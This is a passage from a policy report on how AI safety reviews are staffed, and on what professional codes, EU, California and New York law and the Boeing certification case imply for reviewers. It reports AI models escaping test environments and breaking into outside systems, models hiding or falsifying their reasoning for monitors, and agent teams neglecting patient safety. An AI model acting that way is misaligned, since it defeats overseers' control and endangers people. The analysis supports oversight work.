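These reviews covered product changes, most of them much smaller than the release of a new AI model. An AI company could still accidentally copy a weakness in the design. The people who want the launch describe the product at the start and certify their own compliance at the end, so much of the self-review happens outside the AI system. Even a perfect system could not flag a risk missing from the questionnaire. Somebody also has to decide which changes count as low-risk, and an overloaded department has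 a reason to classify as many as possible that way.

### When several agents share the work

Companies increasingly divide large jobs among several AI agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, made up of a project manager and eight programmers all running on the same Claude model. One task was to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

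The agents had to choose between cost and safety, which the researchers measured as the share of sepsis cases caught. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Discharging the other 73 at $500 each would bring the average cost per patient to $1,445.

With Mythos Preview, teams scored 59 percentage points lower on average than single agents, so their software missed about 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A good result from a single agent, or from a team on another task, therefore poorly predicts how a team will behave.

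Srinivasan and colleagues traced much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished software on real data, and less likely to try to fix it when they saw that it would harm patients. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. The difference fell to 4 points after the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the software, discovered the harm and tried to fix it.

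Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems in the whole system. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety did not close the gap with single agents either. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work, and to make one programmer the safety lead, responsible for the finished system and allowed to change any part of it. On the sepsis task, this combination brought the teams back to the level of single agents. On the news task, it did so for every model except Opus 4.6, where it closed only part of the gap.

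The explanation is less certain than the scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and judged who had tested, noticed or fixed what, with access to each run's final result. It had to quote evidence for every judgement, but the results could still have biased its judgements. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. The study covered only Claude models, and its agents were building software and writing consulting proposals, not reviewing a model's safety.

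Even so, a company that splits a safety review among agents should take the result seriously. One agent might check the biology tests, another the cyber tests and a third the transcripts. Each could do its part well while none assesses whether the model is safe to release. Human teams can fail in the same way, which is one concern about OpenAI's decision to spread its preparedness work across several teams.

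### Relief or self-review

Automation reduces reviewers' workload when checking the result takes much less time than doing the work. Suppose the reviewer with three 30-hour reviews spends 12 hours of each one reading transcripts. If a model does the reading and the reviewer needs three hours to check it, each review takes 21 hours. All three take 63 hours, which is still 23 more than the 40 available. The easiest way to save another nine hours would be to drop the checks, even though they are what makes the automation safe.

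Some checks on a model's work are easy. After a model repairs a test, staff can run the repaired version on an older model whose score they already know. If the score changes, the repair probably altered more than the fault. Judging whether a model summarized 50 experiments fairly is much harder, because a person may have to read the experiments.

The clearest case of self-review is when a model helps produce the evidence about itself, as Opus 4.6 did. Using a different model from the same company is better, but the two may share blind spots. Suppose two models each find 80% of faults. If their misses are unrelated, only 4% of faults get past both. If 10% of faults are invisible to both because the models learned from similar data, about 11% get past them. A model from another developer might share fewer of these blind spots, and if its weights are downloadable, a company could run it on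 its own computers without sending its secrets to anyone.

Adding a human reviewer does not automatically solve the problem. Anthropic's staff sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors, and a reviewer who approves whatever the model concludes adds no further check. A sensible division of work would let models do the searching, marking and first criticism, keep the model under review away from its own tests, and have someone other than its developers read every change to the test software. One named person should be responsible for the whole assessment, with enough time to read the evidence and the authority to delay the release until they have read it.

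## What professional codes ask of safety reviewers

Even a reviewer who is responsible for a whole assessment may be ordered to approve it before it is ready. A licensed structural engineer in that position can reply that signing an unsafe plan could end their career. The employer has reason to take this seriously because engineering has an agreed standard of competence, the engineer owes a duty to the public as well as to the employer, and a body outside the company can punish a breach.

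AI safety staff have only some of the features of an established profession. There is no agreed qualification for judging whether a model is safe, and teams include virologists, security specialists and machine-learning researchers. Several professional societies have codes that put the public first, but reviewers don't have to join one to do their job, and most need no licence. There is no public count of how many reviewers are members.

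### Three codes compared

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 2018) addresses its code to everyone who works in computing, including students. IEEE, a society for electrical engineers that also covers much of computing, has a shorter code for its members. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), an American society, has the code with the most detailed rules about signatures.

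| | ACM | IEEE | NSPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public safety | The public good is the main consideration | Hold public safety, health and welfare paramount | Hold public safety, health and welfare paramount |
| Competence | Work only within one's competence, and disclose missing expertise | Be qualified, or fully disclose one's limitations first | Accept only work one is qualified for, and never sign outside one's competence |
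| Conflicts of interest | Be open about anything that might undermine independent judgement | Avoid conflicts where possible and disclose the rest to the people affected | Disclose all known or potential conflicts |
| Refusing to approve | No rule on signatures, but some unpredictable systems should not be deployed | No specific rule | Approve only documents that meet applicable standards |
| Reporting danger | Report signs of risk, and consider whistleblowing if leaders do not act | Promptly disclose factors that might endanger the public | If overruled when life or property is in danger, notify the employer and other appropriate authorities |
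| Who faces discipline | ACM members | IEEE members | Licensed engineers, under their state board's own rules |
| Heaviest sanction | Expulsion from ACM | Expulsion from IEEE | Loss of licence |

Of the three codes, only ACM's has a rule on machine learning. Under this rule, members should take extraordinary care over the risks of machine learning systems. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its developers should reassess it frequently as people use it, or not deploy it. If the system is deployed, a review team that follows the rule continues to assess it after launch.

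A separate code, ACM's *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice*, applies more directly to the reviewer's job. Under this code, engineers may approve software only if they have a well-founded belief that it is safe and passes appropriate tests. ACM lists the code among its current policies.

The three main codes have no rule about having too little time, unlike the accountants' code. The closest they come is the ACM code's provision that members should judge whether an assignment is feasible before accepting it.

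### Who can punish a breach

Although ACM addresses its code to the whole field, it can discipline only members. Penalties range from a letter of admonishment to a ban on publishing with ACM or expulsion. ACM normally accepts complaints only within 180 days of the alleged breach. It aims to finish a preliminary inquiry within six months. At its recent pace, Anthropic would release about six more models in that time. If a case goes to a hearing before ACM's full council, three-quarters of the council must vote for any sanction.

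Don Gotterbarn, who led the task force behind ACM's 2018 code, told Xconomy that ACM had disciplined or expelled some members under the previous code, but said, "It didn't happen a lot." He said ACM aimed to talk with people and help them repair any harm.

IEEE (2022) accepts complaints for five years, which is more useful when a fault in a model is slow to appear. Its board can censure, suspend or expel a member, or remove a senior grade of membership. IEEE may also support an engineer whose livelihood is at risk because they followed its code, for example by publishing comments or by taking part in a court case as an outside adviser on the ethical issues. A reviewer could ask for this help but could not count on it, because the board decides each request.

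Losing an ACM or IEEE membership could embarrass a researcher who publishes in the society's journals, but it wouldn't stop an AI company from employing them. The rules also apply to managers only if they are members. A vice-president who punished someone for reporting a breach of ACM's code in good faith could face a complaint under the code only if the vice-president belonged to ACM.

NSPE asks its members to follow its code but does not adjudicate disputes between private parties. Pitts (2024), in *A Comparison between the NSPE Code of Ethics and the Board Rules*, explained to engineers in Oklahoma that the power to discipline engineers lies with state licensing boards. A board can take away the right to practise only from someone who has a licence.

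### Lawyers, accountants and engineers on a safety team

Some reviewers are licensed in another profession and keep its duties when they join an AI company, but it is less clear whether those duties cover judgements about a model.

An in-house lawyer's client is the company. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer who knows that a colleague is breaking the law in a way likely to cause the company substantial injury must normally report this to senior managers and, if necessary, the board. The lawyer may also reveal confidential information to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury. But a lawyer who grades transcripts may not be practising law, in which case the rules on competence and on conflicts between clients might not apply to that work. The ban on dishonesty would still apply, because it also covers what lawyers do outside legal practice.

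IESBA's rules forbid accountants from knowingly associating themselves with misleading reports. The more specific duties in those rules concern work that calls for accounting or related skills, such as checking whether the review team's budget matches its workload. Deciding whether a model could help someone make a virus is hard to fit into that description. A licensed engineer would need to ask the state board whether it regards a safety assessment as engineering.

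The company should therefore tell these reviewers in writing what their role is. Otherwise a colleague may assume that the lawyer on the team has checked the assessment as a lawyer, when the lawyer has only read some transcripts.

### Confidentiality and the duty to warn

A safety reviewer learns things that competitors and attackers would like to know, so a duty to keep secrets limits every duty to warn. ACM's code lets members disclose confidential evidence that someone has broken the law, the organisation's own rules, or the code itself, but only to appropriate authorities. An ACM member would therefore have grounds to report a company that launched a model without an assessment its own safety framework requires. If the company followed a framework that was too weak, the member would have to argue that the launch broke ACM's code.

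One clause of NSPE's code forbids engineers to disclose an employer's confidential business or technical information without consent, with no exception, but another allows disclosure where the law or the code authorises or requires it. The code also requires engineers to notify an appropriate authority when someone overrules them and puts lives at risk. The sensible reading is that the duty to warn takes priority over confidentiality in that narrow case. IEEE's code has no clause on employers' secrets, but it also does not specify who should receive a warning.

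A reviewer can often warn people without revealing much. For example, the reviewer can tell a board member that a model broke into a test network without describing the software flaw it used. Publishing the flaw could cause the harm the reviewer wants to prevent.

Going public first is harder to justify. NSPE's *Social Media Criticism* concerns an engineer who posts a video attacking another firm's bridge work without contacting the firm or the authorities. The video draws hundreds of comments questioning the bridge's safety, and the firm hears of it only from a client. Posting first meant that the people able to fix the bridge found out late if the engineer was right, and that the public was frightened needlessly if the engineer was wrong.

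None of these codes cancels an employment contract. ACM tells members to challenge a rule through existing channels before breaking it for ethical reasons, and to accept responsibility for the consequences if they do break it. The next section covers whether a reviewer has legal protection.

### An unfinished assessment due on Friday

Suppose a reviewer has done 20 hours of a 30-hour review of a coding agent and has found nothing alarming so far. The remaining ten hours are for testing whether the agent can break into other companies' computers. On Wednesday the vice-president in charge of the agent tells the reviewer to sign, by Friday, a statement that the agent "has passed its safety review".

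| Code | Requires | Permits | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACM | Make no misleading claims, and report any issue that might create a major risk | Asking for more time or a better-qualified colleague; whistleblowing if leaders ignore a risk | Whether ten missing hours amount to such an issue |
| IEEE | Make honest and realistic claims, and disclose dangers promptly | Signing a statement limited to the completed tests | Whom to warn, and what to do if the company goes ahead |
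| NSPE | Include all relevant information, and refuse to sign work that falls short of applicable standards | Pressing for more tests after the company has said no | Which standards apply to an AI safety review, and which authority to notify |

All three codes rule out signing the statement as it stands, because it would lead the decision-maker to believe that someone had run the missing tests. The reviewer could instead write, "I found no serious problem in the tests listed below. Nobody has tested whether the agent can break into outside systems, and I have no opinion on that." The reviewer could honestly sign that by Friday, but it would not count as approval under the Software Engineering Code, which requires a well-founded belief that the product is safe.

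In *Software Design Testing*, NSPE's ethics board considered an engineer who thought a product needed more tests. It concluded that the engineer had to recommend the tests to the company and explain why, so that the company could make an informed decision. The coding agent's reviewer likewise has to explain why ten more hours are needed, but the company still makes the decision about the launch.

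If the company refuses, the reviewer's duty depends on the danger. Another of the board's opinions, reprinted in the training course *Ethics for Professional Engineers*, holds that an engineer has a right but no duty to keep pressing when public safety is not at stake. But NSPE's code requires the engineer to notify the employer and any other appropriate authority if the refusal endangers life or property.

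A test that nobody has run is weak evidence of danger. The reviewer would have a stronger case if an earlier version of the agent had escaped from a test environment, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026. If the reviewer had run the test and watched the agent break in, all three codes would require a report.

NSPE goes further when an employer insists that an engineer complete or sign plans that do not meet engineering standards, requiring the engineer to notify the proper authorities and withdraw from the project. This rule works for a bridge because there is a building code and an official who enforces it. For the coding agent, the closest standard may be the company's own framework, which the vice-president may have helped write.

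Stalling is a poor way to avoid work that seems unsafe. In NSPE's *Silent Dissent*, a manager asks an engineer to modify a questionable design for a fuel tank. The engineer claims to be working on it, never starts, and leaves the company without telling anyone about the concerns. The engineer has avoided putting their name to the design, but the manager still believes the work is under way, and whoever takes it over will not know that anyone had doubts. An AI safety reviewer who lets a review deadline pass in silence could do more harm if silence counts as approval, because the agent would be released.

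### Whether safety review should become a licensed profession

The best argument for a licence is that it would make a reviewer's refusal harder to get around. Today, if one reviewer won't sign, a vice-president can ask another. If every qualified reviewer risked the same penalty for a false signature, the replacement would have the same reason to refuse. A licensing board could also discipline reviewers even after they changed companies, and set a minimum amount of testing that no employer could reduce.

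The risk of losing a licence could also outweigh the reviewer's interest in the company's shares. In an earlier example, objecting to a launch cost the reviewer $10,000 in lost share value. Suppose losing a licence would cost $1 million in future pay, and a false signature has a 2% chance of leading to that. The expected cost of signing is then $20,000, so objecting is cheaper. If the board rarely punishes anyone and the chance is only 0.5%, the expected cost falls to $5,000 and signing is cheaper. Judging by ACM's record, the lower figure is quite possible.

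The main argument against licensing is that nobody yet knows enough to write the exam. An engineer can calculate whether a beam will hold, but according to Marks, a researcher quoted by Fortune (2026), the AI field has no reliable way to align its systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Benchmarks saturate within months, and a syllabus could become outdated as quickly. A licence might then lead the public to believe that reviewers can guarantee more than they can.

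The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying introduced a licensing exam for American software engineers in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. Few employers required the licence, so few engineers had a reason to get it. A law requiring the licence would solve that problem but not the lack of settled knowledge.

Licensing would also shrink the supply of reviewers, at least at first. If two members of the earlier team of six, which had a load of 80%, did not qualify, the other four would have a load of 120%, and the backlog would grow every week. A licence also does not stop an employer from assigning too much work. Missouri's overloaded public defenders all had licences, and when the state's Supreme Court disciplined one of them, the punishment fell on an overworked lawyer instead of on those who had failed to pay for more lawyers. AI companies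 could shift blame onto their reviewers in the same way.

Regulating signatures on safety reviews would be a more practical first step than regulating the whole occupation, because a regulator could penalise false signatures without first deciding what every reviewer should study. NSPE's code allows one engineer to take responsibility for an entire project if the qualified engineer who prepared each technical part signs that part. An AI company could similarly have its biology lead sign the biology findings and its cyber lead sign the cyber findings, with one named person signing for the whole. NSPE also bars engineers from signing documents they did not prepare or direct, a useful rule when a model has drafted the assessment.

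Professional societies have started to address AI safety reviewers. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) has adopted a position on AI that gives ethical responsibility to "AI professionals" as well as engineers and calls for rigorous testing and continuous monitoring. But AI professionals without a licence are not accountable to a licensing board.

### How staff have protested without a licence

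AI company employees who object to their employers' decisions have mostly resigned, signed letters or talked to reporters. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) describes two departures in one week in February, including that of an OpenAI researcher who cited ethical concerns.

The most widely read resignation came in September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic. He wrote on X that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Coxon also accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing towards self-improving AI.

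Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months, and employees must stay six months before they own any of their shares. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) quotes Coxon as saying he had nothing more to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic. Giving up shares is good evidence of sincerity. Coxon still held shares in OpenAI, a previous employer and Anthropic's main rival, but he had criticised OpenAI just as strongly.

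By resigning, a reviewer can show the public how worried insiders are. But resigning is a poor way to stop a particular release, because the reviewer no longer sees the test results and can no longer refuse to sign off. It also leaves the other reviewers with more work. If a team of six had a load of 80% and one resigned, the load on the other five would rise to 96%, and the average wait before a review starts would rise from under three weeks to about 19 weeks.

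Signing a letter lets people object while keeping their jobs. The letter "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, had 1,134 signatories on its first day, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). A day later, Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described it as a request for the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary.

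The letter followed OpenAI's disclosure a week earlier that its models had broken into outside companies' systems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause training (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). OpenAI supported the letter's aim. In a statement reproduced by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the company said the world may at some point need to pace AI development, and that it hoped to contribute to government-led work on the tools.

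The letter was not really a protest against management, since a chief executive was among the signatories. It asked for a future ability to slow down, so a person could sign it and still approve a rushed release without contradicting themselves. Staff have made more specific demands about military use of AI. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed "We Will Not Be Divided", which urged their companies to resist pressure from the US military to loosen limits on how it uses AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*.

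In November, Mills reported for Axios on dissent that is closer to the reviewers' own work. According to the article's sources, many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest unreleased models can be safely released. Staff were debating whether to keep such models for internal use and whether to train new ones at all. Several employees thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were. Sources also described models that hide their reasoning or write a false version of it to satisfy human monitors, which would undermine evidence that reviewers rely on.

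Anthropic answered that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility begins in training. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI had announced six days before the article appeared that it had paused some training and delayed GPT-6.1 Astra to bring the model up to its safety standards. The delay is better evidence than a general promise because it held back a product the company wanted to sell. But it is unclear from OpenAI's account whether a reviewer refused to approve the model or executives acted on their own.

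The sources were anonymous, so outsiders cannot tell how many of them review models or whether any had refused to approve one. Anonymity protects a worried employee's job, but it also prevents outsiders from asking that employee which test failed.

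## What the law requires of companies and gives to reviewers

A reviewer who reports to the authorities under their own name can explain which test failed, but may lose their job unless the law protects them. Europe, California and New York have laws that bear on this risk and, to a lesser extent, on the time and staff that reviewers get. The most detailed rules are in a voluntary European code. None of these laws sets a minimum number of reviewers.

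### Europe's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce "systemic risks", such as large-scale cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and loss of human control. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), written by independent experts, supplies most of the practical detail that the Act leaves out. Its Safety and Security chapter covers who should assess the risks and with what resources.

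The chapter separates the people who create risk from those who assess it. Executives who run research and products remain responsible for managing the dangers of their models. A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, is in charge of the risk assessments and must not also run research or products. A board committee or another independent body oversees both, and a head of internal audit or someone similar tells that body whether the process works. Companies may organise this differently, but a company that adopts this whole arrangement normally counts as complying.

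These rules would stop the vice-president in charge of a coding agent from also running its safety review. The chief executive could still release the agent against the reviewers' advice, because the risk executive would have no veto.

Signatories also promise that their boards and senior executives will oversee whether the people responsible for risk have appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. An appendix lists what the teams that test models need: access to the version with the fewest safeguards, engineers to fix faulty test software, enough computing power to repeat tests, "adequate staffing" and enough time. Samwald and colleagues give at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most systemic risks and test methods.

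OpenAI spent a week on GPT-4o's catastrophic-risk tests, about a quarter of the 20 days. But the 20 days also cover preparation, some of which OpenAI's team had done beforehand. The figure is also only an example, so a company with well-tried tests could defend a shorter period.

The 20 days apply to the full assessment a signatory must complete before putting a model on the European market. Lighter automated tests can be enough at earlier stages, so Anthropic's 24-hour check before using Claude Mythos Preview internally might have been enough.

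At Anthropic's recent pace of about 13 models a year, 20 business days per model would add up to 260, or every weekday in the year. Separate teams can work in parallel, and a company can do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that add no material risk. This shortcut can still require judgement, as Anthropic's lighter review of Haiku 5.5 did.

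The code also creates work. Signatories must normally update their report on a top model at least every six months, and check at least once a year whether they are following their own framework. If a company signed without hiring anyone, its reviewers could have less time for each model.

The commitments on protecting staff are looser. Companies promise to promote a "healthy risk culture", and Samwald and colleagues list examples of this. One is giving the staff who assess risk enough independence to be unbiased. Another is not retaliating against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks and has reasonable grounds to believe it. Retaliation includes dismissal, negative performance reviews and a hostile workplace. Because these are only examples, a company could neglect one and argue that its culture was still healthy.

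The binding protection comes from the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive, which the AI Act extends to reports of breaches of the Act. It covers contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, and lets them go straight to the authorities. If a whistleblower is then treated badly at work, the employer has to prove that it had another reason for the treatment. A reviewer in Dublin can rely on this more easily than one in San Francisco, who would probably have to bring any claim under American law.

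### Who has signed, and what enforcement has involved

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 organisations that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety chapter. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Meta are not on the list. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), which covers the start of enforcement, reports that Meta had declined to sign.

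Signing the code gives a company a simpler way to show that it complies with the AI Act, though following the code is not conclusive proof. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, officials will focus on whether signatories follow the code. Companies that have not signed must explain how their own measures satisfy the Act, and can expect more requests for information. A signatory can withdraw at any time, but the Act would still apply to it.

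The Act's duties for these companies began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand documents, test models itself, order changes and impose fines. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

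The office sent its first formal requests for information that August, on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* and on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Some questions concerned independent evaluations and monitoring after release. On 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about models that had escaped from test environments. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

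Virkkunen has also warned that competition could lead companies to sell models they have not tested enough, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. The AI Office could use its powers to obtain the unpublished figures on how many people reviewed a model and for how many hours.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a framework describing how it assesses catastrophic risk, how it reviews those assessments before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company, and how it uses internal governance to ensure that staff follow the process. A catastrophic risk is the risk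 that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

The developer must then comply with its own framework. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But SB 53 does not specify who should appoint reviewers or how much time they should get, so a company could disclose a weak review arrangement and follow it.

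The whistleblower section protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which describes safety reviewers almost exactly. It doesn't cover contractors or other employees, for example a product engineer who happens to see an alarming result. A separate California law protects employees in general when they report suspected lawbreaking to the government.

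Under SB 53, a reviewer may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a protected colleague with the power to investigate. The reviewer needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated the Act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. The Act does not cover talking to a newspaper. In a retaliation case, the reviewer has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report.

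Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company. The company must update the person who reported every month and tell its officers and directors about reports at least quarterly, except any officer or director the report accuses. Anthropic's quarterly updates to its board fit the quarterly requirement.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that dropped the ban and followed California in requiring published frameworks. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and can fine repeat offenders up to $3 million. The amended Act has no whistleblower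 section, so reviewers rely on the state's general labour law, which also covers contractors and former employees and protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public safety.

### Bills that have not become law

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which a bipartisan group of senators introduced in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors nationwide. They could report a company's failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger, even if the company had broken no other law. Anyone who lost their job for reporting would be entitled to reinstatement and double back pay, and employment contracts could not waive these rights.

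AI legislation in the United States had largely stalled by 30 November 2026, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Bills that the current Congress does not pass will expire in early January, when Democrats take control of both chambers.

Congress had not overridden state AI laws by early December either. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge some of them in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law. An industry draft from October 2026 would have overridden certain state AI laws and let the government block dangerous models only when they posed imminent catastrophic harm, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Reviewers could lose SB 53's protections under a broad override unless the federal law replaced them.

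Massachusetts may go further than California. Its Senate has passed a provision requiring independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, explains that the House version has no such provision and that the two chambers must agree by 5 January 2027 or start again.

### Whether understaffing alone breaks the law

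In Europe, a signatory to the code that gave its testing team too few people or too little time would breach its commitments even if the model turned out to be safe. However, the Commission could impose a fine only if it found a breach of the Act, which requires adequate evaluation but has no staffing rule. The company could argue that a small team had done the job, and company records showing that tests were missing would probably matter more than the team's size.

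Under California's SB 53, understaffing is a violation only if it makes the company break its framework or say something misleading. If a framework promises three weeks of expert testing and reviewers get one, the company has failed to comply. If it promises only "appropriate testing", the attorney general would have to argue that one week was not appropriate. The law therefore gives company lawyers a reason to remove numbers from the framework, although those numbers would be the most useful part for reviewers.

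Breaking a voluntary policy may not violate the law either. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, cites this as evidence that a company will submit one document for the law and keep another for real use. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so promises outside the framework still carry some legal risk.

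If the company in the earlier example announced that its coding agent had passed its safety review when nobody had run the break-in tests, the announcement might be a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. A reviewer who reported it to the attorney general would have a good case for protection. A reviewer who reported only that the team had 90 hours of work and 40 hours to do it would have a weaker case, because overload is not itself a violation in California and it may be hard to show that it creates a specific danger. The reviewer should therefore report which tests are missing and what harm they were meant to detect.

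### Data protection officers and the X-FAB ruling

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation already requires many organisations to appoint an internal reviewer, called a data protection officer, who checks whether they handle personal data lawfully. Under Article 38, the employer must give the officer the resources needed for the job. The employer may not tell the officer how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise them for doing it. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management.

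Understaffing can therefore be a breach in itself, with fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover. European regulators advise employers to set aside a fixed percentage of a part-time officer's hours for data protection, so that other duties do not take up that time. Despite the guarantee, a 2023 survey by 25 authorities found that some officers lacked the resources they needed.

Article 38 separately allows an officer to have other duties, but the employer must make sure that they do not create a conflict of interest. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this rule in *X-FAB Dresden* (2023). X-FAB, a German chipmaker, had dismissed its data protection officer, who also chaired the works council, the elected body that represents employees. The company argued that nobody could do both jobs without a conflict.

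The court held that a conflict may exist if the officer's other role involves deciding why and how the organisation processes personal data. National courts must judge this case by case, looking at the organisation's structure and internal rules. The court also said countries may require a good reason to dismiss an officer, as Germany does, as long as this does not protect an officer who has a conflict or is no longer qualified. Germany's Federal Labour Court then ruled in X-FAB's favour. A works council decides which employee data it needs and how to use it, so its chair would have been checking decisions they had helped to make.

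Applied to AI, the test would bar anyone who decides what a model is for and how to train it from leading its safety review. It might not exclude an engineer who built one safeguard to someone else's design, though the internal auditors' rule on self-review normally would. The ruling also does not treat lack of time as a conflict, so an overloaded officer would have to rely on the guarantee of resources.

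### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that a new aircraft is safe before airlines can fly it. US law lets the agency delegate much of this work to the manufacturer's employees, who check designs and approve documents on the FAA's behalf while the manufacturer pays their salaries. At Boeing, about 1,500 people did this work.

Two Boeing 737 MAXs crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a flight-control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor. The House transportation committee's final report, in September 2020, described a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation. The pilot considered the result catastrophic. At least four Boeing employees who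 worked on the FAA's behalf knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency.

The committee also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees. Of those who responded, 39% reported undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Respondents named workload and schedule as important causes of the pressure. In 2019, an international panel of aviation regulators separately found signs of undue pressure, which it thought might come from conflicting priorities. The survey covered Boeing's aircraft in general, so it cannot show that pressure caused a particular mistake on the MAX, but it is still the closest documented parallel to an overloaded safety reviewer whose employer wants to launch.

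Congress changed the system in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve each new employee whom a manufacturer chooses for this work, and manufacturers may not stop these employees from talking to the agency. The Act also bans supervisors at makers of large passenger aircraft from interfering with these employees. Interference includes threats, harassment, and assigning other duties that conflict with their work for the FAA.

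That last provision comes close to making some kinds of overload an offence. It would cover a manager who filled an employee's week with product work, but not necessarily one who assigned too many certification tasks.

In 2024, an expert panel required by Congress found that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate, particularly through salaries and the rankings that decide whom to furlough. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's published rules cover reviewers' pay, so the same gap could exist at either company.

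### What AI companies could borrow, and at what cost

| Rule | What it would change in AI | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Employers must provide the necessary resources | Understaffing would be a breach even without an accident | More staff, and disputes over what is necessary |
| Employers may not instruct or penalise the reviewer | The lead reviewer could report overload straight to the chief executive or the board | It becomes harder to remove a poor reviewer |
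| Reviewers may not hold a conflicting role | The head of research could not lead the safety review | Small companies may lack a second expert |
| A regulator approves the reviewers | A company could not simply pick agreeable ones | The regulator needs its own experts |
| Supervisors may not interfere | Giving reviewers conflicting work would be an offence | Investigations, and caution about ordinary management |

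The resource guarantee would probably give reviewers the most help per dollar. At an assumed $300 an hour, the 50 hours missing from the earlier example would cost $15,000, a small sum for a company with $500 million in revenue. Finding a qualified person would be harder than covering that cost. The rule would also need a number, such as the European code's 20 business days, because the employer could dispute what is "necessary".

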